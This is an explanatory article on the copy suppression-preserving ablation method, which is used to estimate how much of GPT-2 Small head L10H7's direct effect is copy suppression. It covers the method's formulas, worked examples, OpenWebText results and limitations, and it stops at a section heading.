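# Copy Suppression-Preserving Ablation (CSPA): measuring how much of an attention head's effect is copy suppression

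## What is copy suppression, and what is the evidence that head L10H7 does it?

Copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) tests a proposed explanation of what L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. L10H7 is an attention head, a part of the model that moves information from earlier words in a text to the current one. The proposed explanation is that it does copy suppression, which means lowering a word's score when the model is about to repeat that word from earlier in the text. CSPA deletes everything the head does except this and compares the model's predictions with those of the intact model. If the predictions barely change, copy suppression accounts for most of the head's effect, but if they change as much as they would with the whole head removed, the explanation is wrong.

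McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced CSPA in *Copy Suppression*, an October preprint, and estimated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of L10H7's effect. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing, Thomas McGrath and Neel Nanda began the work through SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Their revised version (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) appeared in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. It keeps the 76.9% figure and adds evidence from larger models. Both versions are work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks.

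### Background

GPT-2 Small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. It has 12 layers, and each layer has 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, so it is in the second-to-last layer.

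The copy suppression work relies on the description of transformers developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts from the token's embedding, and every head and MLP reads from it and adds its output to it. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can study one head's contribution separately.

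After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score per token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each token has an unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. A head can make "love" more likely as the next token by writing along its unembedding vector, or less likely by writing in the opposite direction.

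A researcher can also apply $W_U$ partway through the network. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. In GPT-2, the lens often produces a sensible prediction of the next token from the middle layers, and the later layers refine that prediction. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens picks up only some of the information in an activation, a limitation that matters for L10H7.

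An attention head writes its output at one position, the destination token, using information from that position and earlier ones, the source tokens. Leaving aside some scaling, its output at destination $D$ is

$$h_D = \sum_{S \le D} A_{D,S}\, W_{OV}\, x_S$$

where $x_S$ is the residual stream at source $S$ and $A_{D,S}$ is the fraction of its attention that $D$ gives to $S$. Each term of the sum is a result vector, the part of the output that comes from one source. The matrix $W_{OV}$ fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. A different matrix, $W_{QK}$, fixes where it attends, by comparing the residual stream at the destination (the query) with the residual stream at each source (the key). Researchers call the two sets of weights the OV circuit and the QK circuit, and as Elhage and colleagues stressed, one can study them separately.

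Researchers find out what a head contributes by removing it and observing how the model's output changes. They can set the head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeroing in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset.

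A head can affect the prediction in two ways. Its output can go straight through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix, which is its direct effect, or it can change what later components do, which is its indirect effect. McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's direct and indirect effects separately on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. Removing the direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102, and removing the indirect effects raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are small against a total loss of a little over 3, as expected for one of 144 heads. But because the direct effect is much larger than the indirect effects, an account of what L10H7 writes to the logits would cover most of what it does for the model.

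### Heads that write against the right answer

Most attention heads with a known function copy, meaning that when they attend to a token, they make the model more likely to predict that token next. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied significantly. It was therefore odd when researchers began to find heads that made attended tokens less likely, and did so reliably on tasks where copying gives the right answer.

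The clearest case came from indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave some milk to". The right continuation is "John", the name mentioned only once. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

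To see which heads produce this gap, they replaced each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. Replacing the contribution of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 cut the logit difference sharply. These are name mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Replacing the contribution of L10H7 or L11H10 increased the logit difference, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

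Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of names through each head's OV matrix and then through the unembedding, and counted how often the name itself was among the top five tokens. Each name mover scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. They then flipped the sign of the OV matrix, so that the top five were the tokens a head pushes down most. L10H7 and L11H10 scored 98% on this test, against 12% for an average head. These two heads do the opposite of what name movers do, hence the label "negative name mover heads". Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads let the model hedge and so avoid a heavy loss when it is confidently wrong, but they did not test the idea.

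*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already reported similar behavior in other models. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier in the text, the head responds to a second "Barack" by making "Obama" a more likely prediction. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the same earlier token as an induction head would but scored negatively on copying. They listed these heads among their unexplained findings. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads, and argue that they and the negative name movers largely do the same thing.

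Both findings come from test data in which the repeated token is the right answer, so a head that reduces repetition will always look harmful there. Ordinary text also contains many places where the model tends to predict a repeated word but a different word is correct.

### The mechanism

The stock example is "All's fair in love and war". McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps, which on this sentence go as follows:

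1. **Prior copying.** By the time the model has processed "and", components in earlier layers are predicting "love" as the next token, copied from earlier in the sentence.
2. **Attention.** L10H7, working at "and", picks up this prediction and attends back to the place where "love" occurred.
3. **Suppression.** It writes against the unembedding vector of "love" at the position of "and", which lowers the logit of "love".

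Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability "love" loses goes to other tokens, including "war". According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the blog post that accompanied the preprint, ablating L10H7 makes the model finish the proverb with "love and love". Similar cases occur in OpenWebText. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model favours a second "Adobe" where the text has "Adobe passwords", and after a mention of stopping "cocaine and", it favours "cocaine" again where the text has "alcohol".

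The same steps explain the IOI result. The name movers write "John" into the residual stream. Because "John" is now predicted, L10H7 attends to the earlier "John" in the prompt and lowers the prediction, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. The head does not need to represent who gave milk to whom. McDougall and colleagues use "negative head" for any head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and copy suppression is their account of how L10H7 does this.

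### Behaviour on ordinary text

A good story about a proverb is weak evidence, so McDougall and colleagues looked for the pattern in OpenWebText. They took the 5% of completions (predictions of a single next token) where L10H7 helped the model most, judged by how much the loss rose once they ablated the head's effect on the output. This 5% accounted for half of the head's total loss-reducing effect. They drew a sample from it and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

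- at the input to L10H7, the logit lens put a token from the context among the ten most likely next tokens;
- that token was one of the two in the context that L10H7 attended to most;
- that token was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled completions. The conditions accept any token in the top ten rather than only the top one, but ten tokens is a small fraction of the 50,257 in the vocabulary. If the head had some other function, the token it attends to most would seldom be among those ten.

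The choice of sample limits the result more than the conditions do, because the sample includes only the completions where L10H7 is most useful. The head could suppress copies in those cases and do something different in the other 95%, which account for the other half of its benefit, or in the cases where it makes the prediction worse. Studying the head's weights can avoid this problem, because they don't depend on which passages a researcher picks.

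### What the weights show

To work out a head's behaviour from its weights, we need a vector that represents "the source token is *love*". The token's embedding is a poor choice in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. With no layers in between, the score for one token following another would be the dot product of their vectors, which is the same in either order, so "Barack" could not predict "Obama" without "Obama" predicting "Barack" equally strongly. The model therefore needs to re-encode its input, and its first MLP layer, MLP0, seems to do this.

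McDougall and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream immediately after MLP0 had added its output, and running the model on 3,000 documents. The average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better without the embeddings. This is consistent with *interpreting GPT*, which had reported that in the largest GPT-2 the input tokens almost disappear from the logit lens after the first layer. McDougall and colleagues therefore use the output of MLP0, $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, as each token's "effective embedding".

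**The OV test.** Suppose L10H7 gives all its attention to one source token, and that position holds information about that token only. The matrix

$$W_U \, W_{OV}^{\mathrm{L10H7}} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

then gives the effect on the output. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the column for "love" lists how much attending to "love" would raise or lower the logit of each token. The diagonal entry is the effect of "love" on "love" itself. For a copying head the diagonal should be strongly positive, and for a copy-suppressing head it should be among the most negative values in its column. For 84.70% of tokens the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative in the column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%.

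The main exceptions are the function words "of", "the", "to", "their" and "this". McDougall and colleagues suggest that these words never needed suppressing. Most words become more likely to appear again after a text uses them, so it is useful for early layers to copy them, but an occurrence of "the" doesn't help predict whether another is coming. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors.

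The result also holds fairly well in real text, where the residual stream at each position contains information about much more than that position's token. In 78.24% of the pairs of source and destination tokens in OpenWebText where L10H7's attention exceeded 10%, the source was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

**The QK test.** The second matrix describes where the head attends:

$$W_U \, W_{QK}^{\mathrm{L10H7}} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

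Each row of this matrix represents a token the model is predicting at the destination, with the query idealised as that token's unembedding vector alone. Each column represents a token that might appear at a source, and each entry is the attention score between the two. If L10H7 attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is predicting, the largest score in each row should be on the diagonal. This was true for 95.72% of tokens.

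L10H7's attention is tuned to the model's predictions rather than to the current token. Because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, if L10H7 simply matched similar vectors, it would attend to earlier copies of the *current* token regardless of what the model predicts next. To check this, McDougall and colleagues reran the test with embeddings in place of unembedding vectors on the query side. The median rank of a token's match with itself worsened from 1 to between 65 and 79, depending on the version of the embedding. L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current token, shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the queries are embeddings and about 1,900 when they are unembedding vectors.

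The match with the head's real attention is weaker than 95.72% suggests. On completions where the head was most useful, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens it attended to most and kept only the part of its key input that lies along each token's effective embedding. Attention to those tokens had averaged 0.21, and it fell by a median of 0.09. Restricting the query to the predicted token's unembedding vector also reduced attention in many cases. The head therefore uses the information in the matrix along with other information that the researchers could not identify.

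### Why these figures do not add up to a share

None of the percentages so far measures how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression. The two weight analyses count vocabulary entries, so "the" gets the same weight as "Adobe", although "the" is far more common in text and is one of the tokens L10H7 suppresses least. They also use ranks, which don't reflect the entries' sizes. The most negative entry in a column may be only slightly more negative than thousands of others, which together could change the prediction more than the diagonal entry does.

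The behavioural test has a similar gap. It sorts completions by whether they fit the pattern, but even in a completion that fits, the head may also have shifted many other logits, and those shifts may account for part of the drop in loss. Multiplying the percentages together wouldn't make sense either, since one describes selected completions and the others describe idealised tokens. To find how much of the head's effect is copy suppression, we need to intervene on ordinary text by keeping the suppression of predicted, repeated tokens and deleting the rest of the head's output, then measure how far the model's predictions move.

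## How does CSPA work, and how is the 76.9% calculated?

CSPA rewrites L10H7's output at every position in a text. It has two parts, which researchers can apply separately or together. The QK ablation restricts which source tokens can contribute to the head's output, and the OV ablation restricts what each one can contribute.

### The two ablations

Both halves of CSPA act on the result vectors that sum to the head's output $h_D$. The result vector from source $S$ to destination $D$ is $r_{D,S} = A_{D,S}\, W_{OV}\, x_S$.

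**QK ablation.** Take the residual stream at $D$ just before L10H7 and apply the logit lens. Look up the probability it gives to each token that occurs in the context, rank the source tokens by that probability, and call the top 5% $K_D$. The result vectors from these sources stay as they are. Every other result vector becomes $\bar r$, its average over a dataset:

$$r'_{D,S} = \begin{cases} r_{D,S} & \text{if } S \in K_D \\ \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

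At "and" in "All's fair in love and war", the result vector from "love" therefore survives, while the one from "in" becomes an average.

Despite its name, the QK ablation doesn't change the head's attention. L10H7 still computes the weights $A_{D,S}$ from its full query and keys, and the ablation only filters the result vectors afterwards. It therefore tests whether the head's effect comes from tokens the model is predicting, but not whether the head attends to those tokens because the model is predicting them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker restriction than projecting the head's query.

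Averages suit this step better than zeros because L10H7 has a default behavior. McDougall notes in *SERI MATS 2023 Streamlit pages*, the guide to the project's code, that the head attends by default to the first position in the text, and that a prediction has to pass some threshold before copy suppression starts. When the model isn't about to repeat anything, most of the head's output probably comes from this default, and an average will be closer to that output than zero would be.

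**OV ablation.** Let $u_S$ be the unembedding vector of the token at source $S$. Project each result vector onto $u_S$, and keep the projection only if it points against $u_S$:

$$\tilde r_{D,S} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{r_{D,S} \cdot u_S}{\lVert u_S \rVert^2}\right) u_S$$

The dot product $r_{D,S} \cdot u_S$ is the amount the result vector adds to the source token's logit, ignoring the scaling that the model applies before the unembedding. If it is negative, the head is suppressing the token, and the projection leaves that amount unchanged. If it is positive, the head is promoting the token, which isn't copy suppression, so the ablation removes the whole vector. The OV ablation therefore reduces each result vector from the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream to at most one.

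CSPA applies both steps, so the rewritten output is

$$\tilde h_D = \sum_{S \in K_D} \tilde r_{D,S} + \sum_{S \notin K_D} \bar r$$

### Changing only the direct path

The rewritten output could replace the original inside layer 10, in which case the rest of the network would react to the change. CSPA instead replaces it at the very end. If $f_D$ is the final residual stream at $D$ in an ordinary run, the modified one is

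$$f'_D = f_D - h_D + \tilde h_D$$

and the unembedding matrix converts $f'_D$ into logits as usual. The MLP in layer 10 and everything in layer 11 have already done their work with the head's original output. A single ordinary run of the model therefore supplies everything the calculation needs, apart from the averages.

CSPA ablates only the direct path from L10H7 to the logits because ablating it raises the loss about six times as much as ablating the indirect paths. This restriction also suits the hypothesis, which is about what L10H7 writes to the logits. If later components could respond to the ablation, the result would mix the head's behaviour with theirs. L11H10 in particular tends to compensate when L10H7 stops suppressing a token.

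Because of this choice, the 76.9% is a share of L10H7's direct effect only, although McDougall and colleagues often describe it more broadly as a share of the head's behaviour.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, the unembedding vector of "love" were $u = (1, 2)$, and the result vector from "love" to "and" were $r = (-3, -1)$. Then

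$$r \cdot u = (-3)(1) + (-1)(2) = -5, \qquad \lVert u \rVert^2 = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$$

The ratio is $-1$, which is negative, so the OV ablation keeps the projection:

$$\tilde r = -1 \times (1, 2) = (-1, -2)$$

The new vector lowers the logit of "love" by 5, as the original did, since $(-1)(1) + (-2)(2) = -5$. The ablation removed the difference between the two vectors, $(-2, 1)$, which has no effect on that logit.

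The projection can still change the head's effect on other words. Suppose the unembedding vector of "war" is $(-1, 0)$. The original result vector raised the logit of "war" by 3, and the projected one raises it by only 1. The head's boost to "war" relative to "love" therefore falls from 8 to 6. CSPA keeps all of the suppression of "love" but loses some of the boost to "war", so the model's probabilities will differ a little from the originals.

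Suppose the filter also kept "fair", with a result vector of $(1, 0)$ and an unembedding vector of $(2, 1)$. Their dot product is 2, which is positive, so the OV ablation deletes the result vector.

### Details the paper leaves open

A reader could implement CSPA from the description above, but might not get exactly 76.9%, because the published text leaves some choices unspecified.

It is unclear what replaces the part that the projection removes. The formula for $\tilde r_{D,S}$ sets it to zero, but in their account of the "love" example, McDougall and colleagues project the result vector and describe the rest as "mean-ablating everything else". On that reading, the removed part takes its average value, and each kept source also contributes the component of $\bar r$ perpendicular to $u_S$. They also don't specify whether $\bar r$ is one average for the whole dataset or a separate one for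 each position.

The 5% cut-off needs a rounding rule, which the paper's text doesn't give. With 1,000 tokens of context, the cut-off keeps 50 sources and rounding hardly matters. But "All's fair in love and" is about six tokens long, and 5% of six is 0.3. The paper's example keeps "love", so the rule must keep at least one source there. The text also doesn't explain how to count a word that occurs several times, or why the threshold is 5%.

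LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, raises a similar problem. The experiments used TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, with settings that reduce LayerNorm to a simple normalisation, so applying the logit lens only requires normalising the residual stream and multiplying by the unembedding matrix. Replacing $h_D$ with $\tilde h_D$ slightly changes the length of the final residual stream, and a programmer can either recompute the last normalisation or hold it at its original value. McDougall and colleagues held it fixed in one of their self-repair experiments but don't state what they did for CSPA. The choice probably makes little difference, since one head contributes only a small part of the final sum.

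The published descriptions do not make these choices clear, so exact replication would depend on the project's code. McDougall identifies a directory in that code that produces the CSPA results.

### From KL divergence to a percentage

After the ablation, every position in the text has two probability distributions for the next token: the intact model's, $\pi$, and the ablated model's, $\pi_{\mathrm{Abl}}$. KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

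$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{Abl}}) = \sum_i \pi_i \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{Abl},i}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and each token counts in proportion to the probability that the intact model gave it.

Loss is the more familiar measure, but it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. It shows how useful the head is, whereas KL divergence shows how much the head changes the predictions, for better or worse. If an ablation improves one prediction and worsens another by the same amount, the average loss also stays the same even though the model is behaving differently. KL divergence is never negative, so differences at one position can't offset differences at another. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and McDougall and colleagues give this as a main reason for choosing it, because it gives "100% explained" a natural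 meaning.

A KL divergence on its own is hard to interpret. An average of 0.01 might be a large error for a head that barely affects the output and a small one for a head that affects it a lot. The calculation therefore needs a reference point for explaining nothing, and mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect provides it. Let $\bar D_{\mathrm{MA}}$ be the average KL divergence under that mean ablation, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}$ the average under CSPA. The ratio $\bar D_{\mathrm{CSPA}} / \bar D_{\mathrm{MA}}$ is the fraction of the damage that remains when copy suppression is still in place. Subtracting it from one gives the fraction that copy suppression prevents:

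$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\bar D_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

The score is 100% if CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect does. The score can go below zero if the part that CSPA keeps moves the predictions further from the originals than the head's average output would.

To continue with invented numbers, if $\bar D_{\mathrm{MA}}$ is 0.05 and $\bar D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}$ is 0.01, the effect explained is $1 - 0.01/0.05$, or 80%.

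The order of the averaging matters here. The formula averages each KL divergence over the dataset and then divides, which is different from working out a percentage at every position and averaging those. Suppose the averages in the example came from two positions. At one of them, mean ablation gives 0.09 and CSPA gives 0.01, so copy suppression explains 89% of the effect. At the other, both give 0.01 and copy suppression explains nothing. The average of the two percentages is only 44%, but the formula gives 80%, because it weights each position by how much the head matters there:

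$$1 - \frac{\sum_i D_{\mathrm{CSPA},i}}{\sum_i D_{\mathrm{MA},i}} = \sum_i w_i \left(1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{CSPA},i}}{D_{\mathrm{MA},i}}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{D_{\mathrm{MA},i}}{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{MA},j}}$$

This weighting is reasonable for measuring a share of the head's total effect, but with it, a few positions where the head has a large effect can count for more than many where it does almost nothing. The 76.9% is therefore not the proportion of predictions on which L10H7 does copy suppression.

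### Results on OpenWebText

McDougall and colleagues calculated the score on OpenWebText for each half of the method and for the two together:

| Ablation | Effect explained | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% | 4.8 points |
| OV only | 81.1% | 18.9 points |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% | 23.1 points |

The QK filter averages away the contributions of about 95% of the source tokens, but this reduces the head's effect by less than 5%. Almost all of L10H7's effect on the output therefore comes from the few tokens in the context that the model predicts are most likely to come next.

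The OV ablation removes about four times as much of L10H7's effect as the QK ablation. It keeps every source, but each one can only lower its own token's logit. This still accounts for 81.1% of the effect, so most of what L10H7 writes is suppression of the exact token it attends to. The remaining 18.9 points come from its effects on other tokens and from any cases where it promotes the token it attends to. Some of these effects are close to copy suppression. For example, when L10H7 attends to "prisons", it may also suppress "prison", and projecting onto the vector for "prisons" keeps that suppression only to the extent that the two words' vectors overlap.

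The two separate losses add up to 23.7 points, close to the 23.1 that CSPA loses. KL divergences don't have to add up this way, and the joint loss would have been much smaller than the sum if both ablations removed the same part of the head's output. They seem to remove mostly different things, so we can estimate how much each contributes to the shortfall. Adding the OV ablation to the QK ablation lowers the score by 18.3 points, from 95.2% to 76.9%, while adding the QK ablation to the OV ablation lowers it by only 4.2. In either order, the OV ablation is responsible for roughly four-fifths of what CSPA fails to explain. A better account of L10H7 would therefore gain most from describing what else the head writes once it attends to a predicted token.

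CSPA explains a larger share of the head's effect on completions where that effect is largest. McDougall and colleagues sorted the OpenWebText completions by how much mean ablation changed the model's predictions, divided them into 100 equal groups, and compared CSPA with mean ablation within each group. In the top group, the 1% of completions with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect. The overall score of 76.9% is a weighted average of the groups' scores, so the other 99% of completions taken together must score below 76.9%.

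*All's Fair in Love and Love* describes how the researchers repeatedly adjusted CSPA to reach this version. They ran an early version on OpenWebText, looked for cases that seemed to be copy suppression but that the ablation failed to preserve, and changed the procedure to capture them. This sensibly brings the ablation closer to the idea behind it, but revising a method to preserve more of the head's behaviour also tends to raise its score. The final procedure has little room for fitting the data, since its main adjustable settings are the 5% threshold and the rule that keeps only negative components.

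## How much does the 76.9% figure show?

McDougall and colleagues claim that copy suppression makes up "at least" 76.9% of L10H7's role on GPT-2 Small's training data. The figure depends on how they measured the head's effect and on how much of its behaviour CSPA leaves alone. When they varied those choices, they got results from 25% to 95.2%.

### Loss instead of KL divergence

The calculation also works with loss instead of KL divergence. Let $L$ be the intact model's loss on one completion and $L_{\mathrm{Abl}}$ its loss after an ablation. A researcher can average either the change, $L_{\mathrm{Abl}} - L$, or its absolute value, $|L_{\mathrm{Abl}} - L|$, and compare CSPA with mean ablation as before. McDougall and colleagues got 82% using the change and 45% using its absolute value.

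The scores differ because increases and decreases in loss can cancel in the first average but not in the second. L10H7 makes predictions worse on almost as many completions as it makes them better. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also make predictions worse on more than a quarter of completions, and L8H10 and L9H5 do so on the majority, even though they help on average.

In an invented example, mean ablation raises the loss by 0.30 on one completion, where the head was helping, and lowers it by 0.20 on another, where the head was doing harm. CSPA raises the first loss by 0.11 and lowers the second by 0.10. The net change falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so CSPA recovers 90% of it. The total absolute change falls only from 0.50 to 0.21, so CSPA recovers 58% of that. CSPA can therefore preserve most of the head's average usefulness while reproducing its effect on individual completions much less well.

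McDougall and colleagues attribute the 45% mainly to the many completions where L10H7 is not very useful. In the 1% of completions with the largest changes in loss, CSPA recovers 73.3% of the absolute change. They also point out that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns low probability. If the actual next token is one of these, L10H7 can change its logit, and so the loss, while barely changing the KL divergence. CSPA keeps only the source tokens that the model already predicts, so it tends to delete such effects, which lowers the loss score but not the KL score.

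Part of the gap probably has a simpler mathematical cause. If an ablation changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_i$, and $y$ is the token that comes next, then approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\delta), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Abl}} - L \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta] - \delta_y$$

Halving every $\delta_i$ halves the change in loss but divides the KL divergence by four. So if CSPA left an error half the size of the head's full effect at every position, it would score 75% on KL divergence and 50% on absolute loss. The real scores, 76.9% and 45%, are close to these. The 76.9% is therefore similar to a share of variance explained, and is compatible with typical errors nearly half as large as the effect. Copy suppression accounts for most of L10H7's direct effect when measured by KL divergence or net loss, but not by absolute loss.

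### High scores for other heads

If CSPA's score measures copy suppression, heads that do something else should score low. McDougall and colleagues checked this on every head in layers 9 to 11, where direct effects tend to be larger than in earlier layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the ablations also recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads.

This is probably because parts of the method aren't specific to suppression. A name mover also has much of its effect through a few tokens the model is already predicting, and the QK filter would keep those. McDougall and colleagues also ran a version of the OV ablation that keeps positive projections as well as negative ones. That version is even less specific, since a copying head writes along the same unembedding vectors in the opposite direction.

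A high score shows that the part of the output CSPA keeps is enough to reproduce most of a head's direct effect, but not that the head is a copy suppressor. Zero is also too low a baseline if ordinary late heads often score above 50%. The case for L10H7 is stronger when the score is combined with the weight analysis, which shows that the head lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to. CSPA is better at ruling out copy suppression than at confirming it. If L10H7 had scored 20%, most of its effect would have had to come from something other than suppressing predicted tokens, however well its weights fitted the pattern.

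### Suppression of related words

CSPA may also undercount copy suppression, because it keeps only the suppression of the exact token that the head attends to. McDougall and colleagues found that in 42% of pairs of source and destination tokens, the source was among the ten tokens L10H7 suppressed most, but not the first. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the source, differing in capitalisation, a leading space, whether it was singular or plural, grammatical form, or how the tokenizer had split the word. For example, when the head attends to "keley", the second half of a split "Berkeley", it suppresses the whole word.

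McDougall and colleagues call this semantic copy suppression and suggest that it describes the head better than suppression of identical tokens. Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one will partly suppress the other in any case. In these examples, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means they point the same way. McDougall and colleagues consider this too low to explain the whole pattern. They don't report a comparison with unrelated tokens that have equally similar vectors, which would test this more directly.

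With a similarity of only 0.52, CSPA could also miss much of the suppression of related words. Suppose a result vector pointed directly opposite the vector for "prison", and the OV ablation projected it onto the vector for "prisons". If the vectors for the two words had the same length, the projection would keep only $0.52^2$, or about 27%, of the suppression of "prison". Some of the 18.9 points that the OV ablation loses could therefore be copy suppression in this broader sense. That would justify "at least", but only for a looser hypothesis than the one CSPA tests. McDougall and colleagues don't report a CSPA score that keeps the suppression of related words.

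### Why the head attends to predicted tokens

CSPA keeps L10H7's real attention weights, so McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter ablation to test whether the model's predictions explain where the head attends. For each token in the context, they recalculated the head's attention score using only the component of the destination's residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. At "and", the score for "love" would depend only on how strongly the residual stream points towards "love". They did not change the OV side.

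This version recovered only 25% of the effect on KL divergence, compared with 95.2% for the QK ablation, which also leaves the OV side unchanged. The unembedding vectors of the predicted tokens therefore explain only a small part of why the head attends to those tokens. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the team had long believed that these vectors were the head's main query input, until this experiment changed their minds.

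The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the ablated version did. In response, McDougall and colleagues projected onto the space spanned by the vectors of all the related tokens rather than one vector, so that "prison" could contribute to attention on "prisons". They also fitted a scale and a bias for every token in the vocabulary to adjust its attention score. With both changes, the ablation's score rose to 61%.

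The fitted values were tested on separate data, so memorisation doesn't explain the increase from 25% to 61%. But there are more than 100,000 of these values, and a bias can make the head attend more to a particular word whether or not the model predicts it. Some of the increase may therefore reflect which words L10H7 tends to attend to, rather than how it responds to predictions.

McDougall and colleagues looked at 6,000 cases to see what the improved version still missed, and found 57 where the KL divergence from the intact model was at least 0.1. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more than one would expect from ordinary text. They concluded that the projection was probably failing to detect copy suppression in these cases, rather than that L10H7 had a different function. The capitalised words are consistent with that explanation, but a head with a separate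 role involving names would produce the same pattern. The 57 cases are also less than 1% of the sample, and many smaller failures could make up much of the missing 39%. McDougall and colleagues write that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions".

Another experiment better supports McDougall and colleagues' reading. On the completions where L10H7 was most useful, they recalculated its attention twice, first using only the part of the query input along the predicted token's unembedding vector, then using only the rest. If the head sometimes attended for reasons unrelated to the prediction, its attention should sometimes drop sharply in the first test but not in the second. This rarely happened. The rest of the query input matters, but it seems to work together with the prediction rather than replace it. They don't know what the rest of the input represents.

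### Evidence from other models

McDougall and colleagues report CSPA scores only for GPT-2 Small. For other models, they use different scores, which can show that a head suppresses repeated tokens but not how much of the head's effect this suppression explains. They repeated the QK weight test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most reduced the model's prediction of the correct name in the IOI task.

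They also compared IOI with anti-induction, the suppression of a repeated pattern's next token, across heads from several families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, a set of open models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes. For each head, they measured how much it lowered the correct name in IOI and the correct next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on each. Random tokens have no grammar or characters, so a head that acts in both settings is probably following a more general rule. However, when the team replaced IOI with ordinary web text, they found some heads that did one without the other.

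Copy suppression is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues examined the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 at positions where the most likely next token had already appeared in the text. Some heads suppressed that token, but much less strongly than the strongest suppressing heads in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that models with more heads distribute the suppression among them. On IOI, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that promote the correct name and heads that suppress it.

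*All's Fair in Love and Love* adds that no other head looked as clean as L10H7 when the team projected each head's output onto unembedding vectors. The OV half of CSPA relies on the same projection, so heads in larger models would probably score lower.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives further support, using prompts that contain false statements, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Earlier researchers had found that strengthening certain heads, including L10H7, made GPT-2 more likely to give the true answer. Campregher and colleagues found that these heads also suppressed the correct answer when the prompt had stated it. This fits copy suppression better than the alternative explanation that the heads recognise and suppress falsehoods. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model,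 the effect of such heads varied more with the subject of the sentence, so a rule that applies equally to every repeated token may describe larger models less well.

Only one later paper appears to use CSPA itself. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used it as one step in sorting the heads that directly affect the IOI answer in Pythia models. They counted a head as copy-suppressing if it scored above 10%, and acknowledged that such thresholds can be arbitrary. This threshold is low, since many late heads in GPT-2 Small score above 50%.

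The heads they labelled in Pythia also differ from L10H7 in that they help with IOI, by lowering the model's prediction of the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already predicts both names strongly before these heads act, and that the heads then suppress the name that occurs more often. Copy suppression can therefore help or hurt on the same task, depending on what earlier layers predict.

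### Why such heads form

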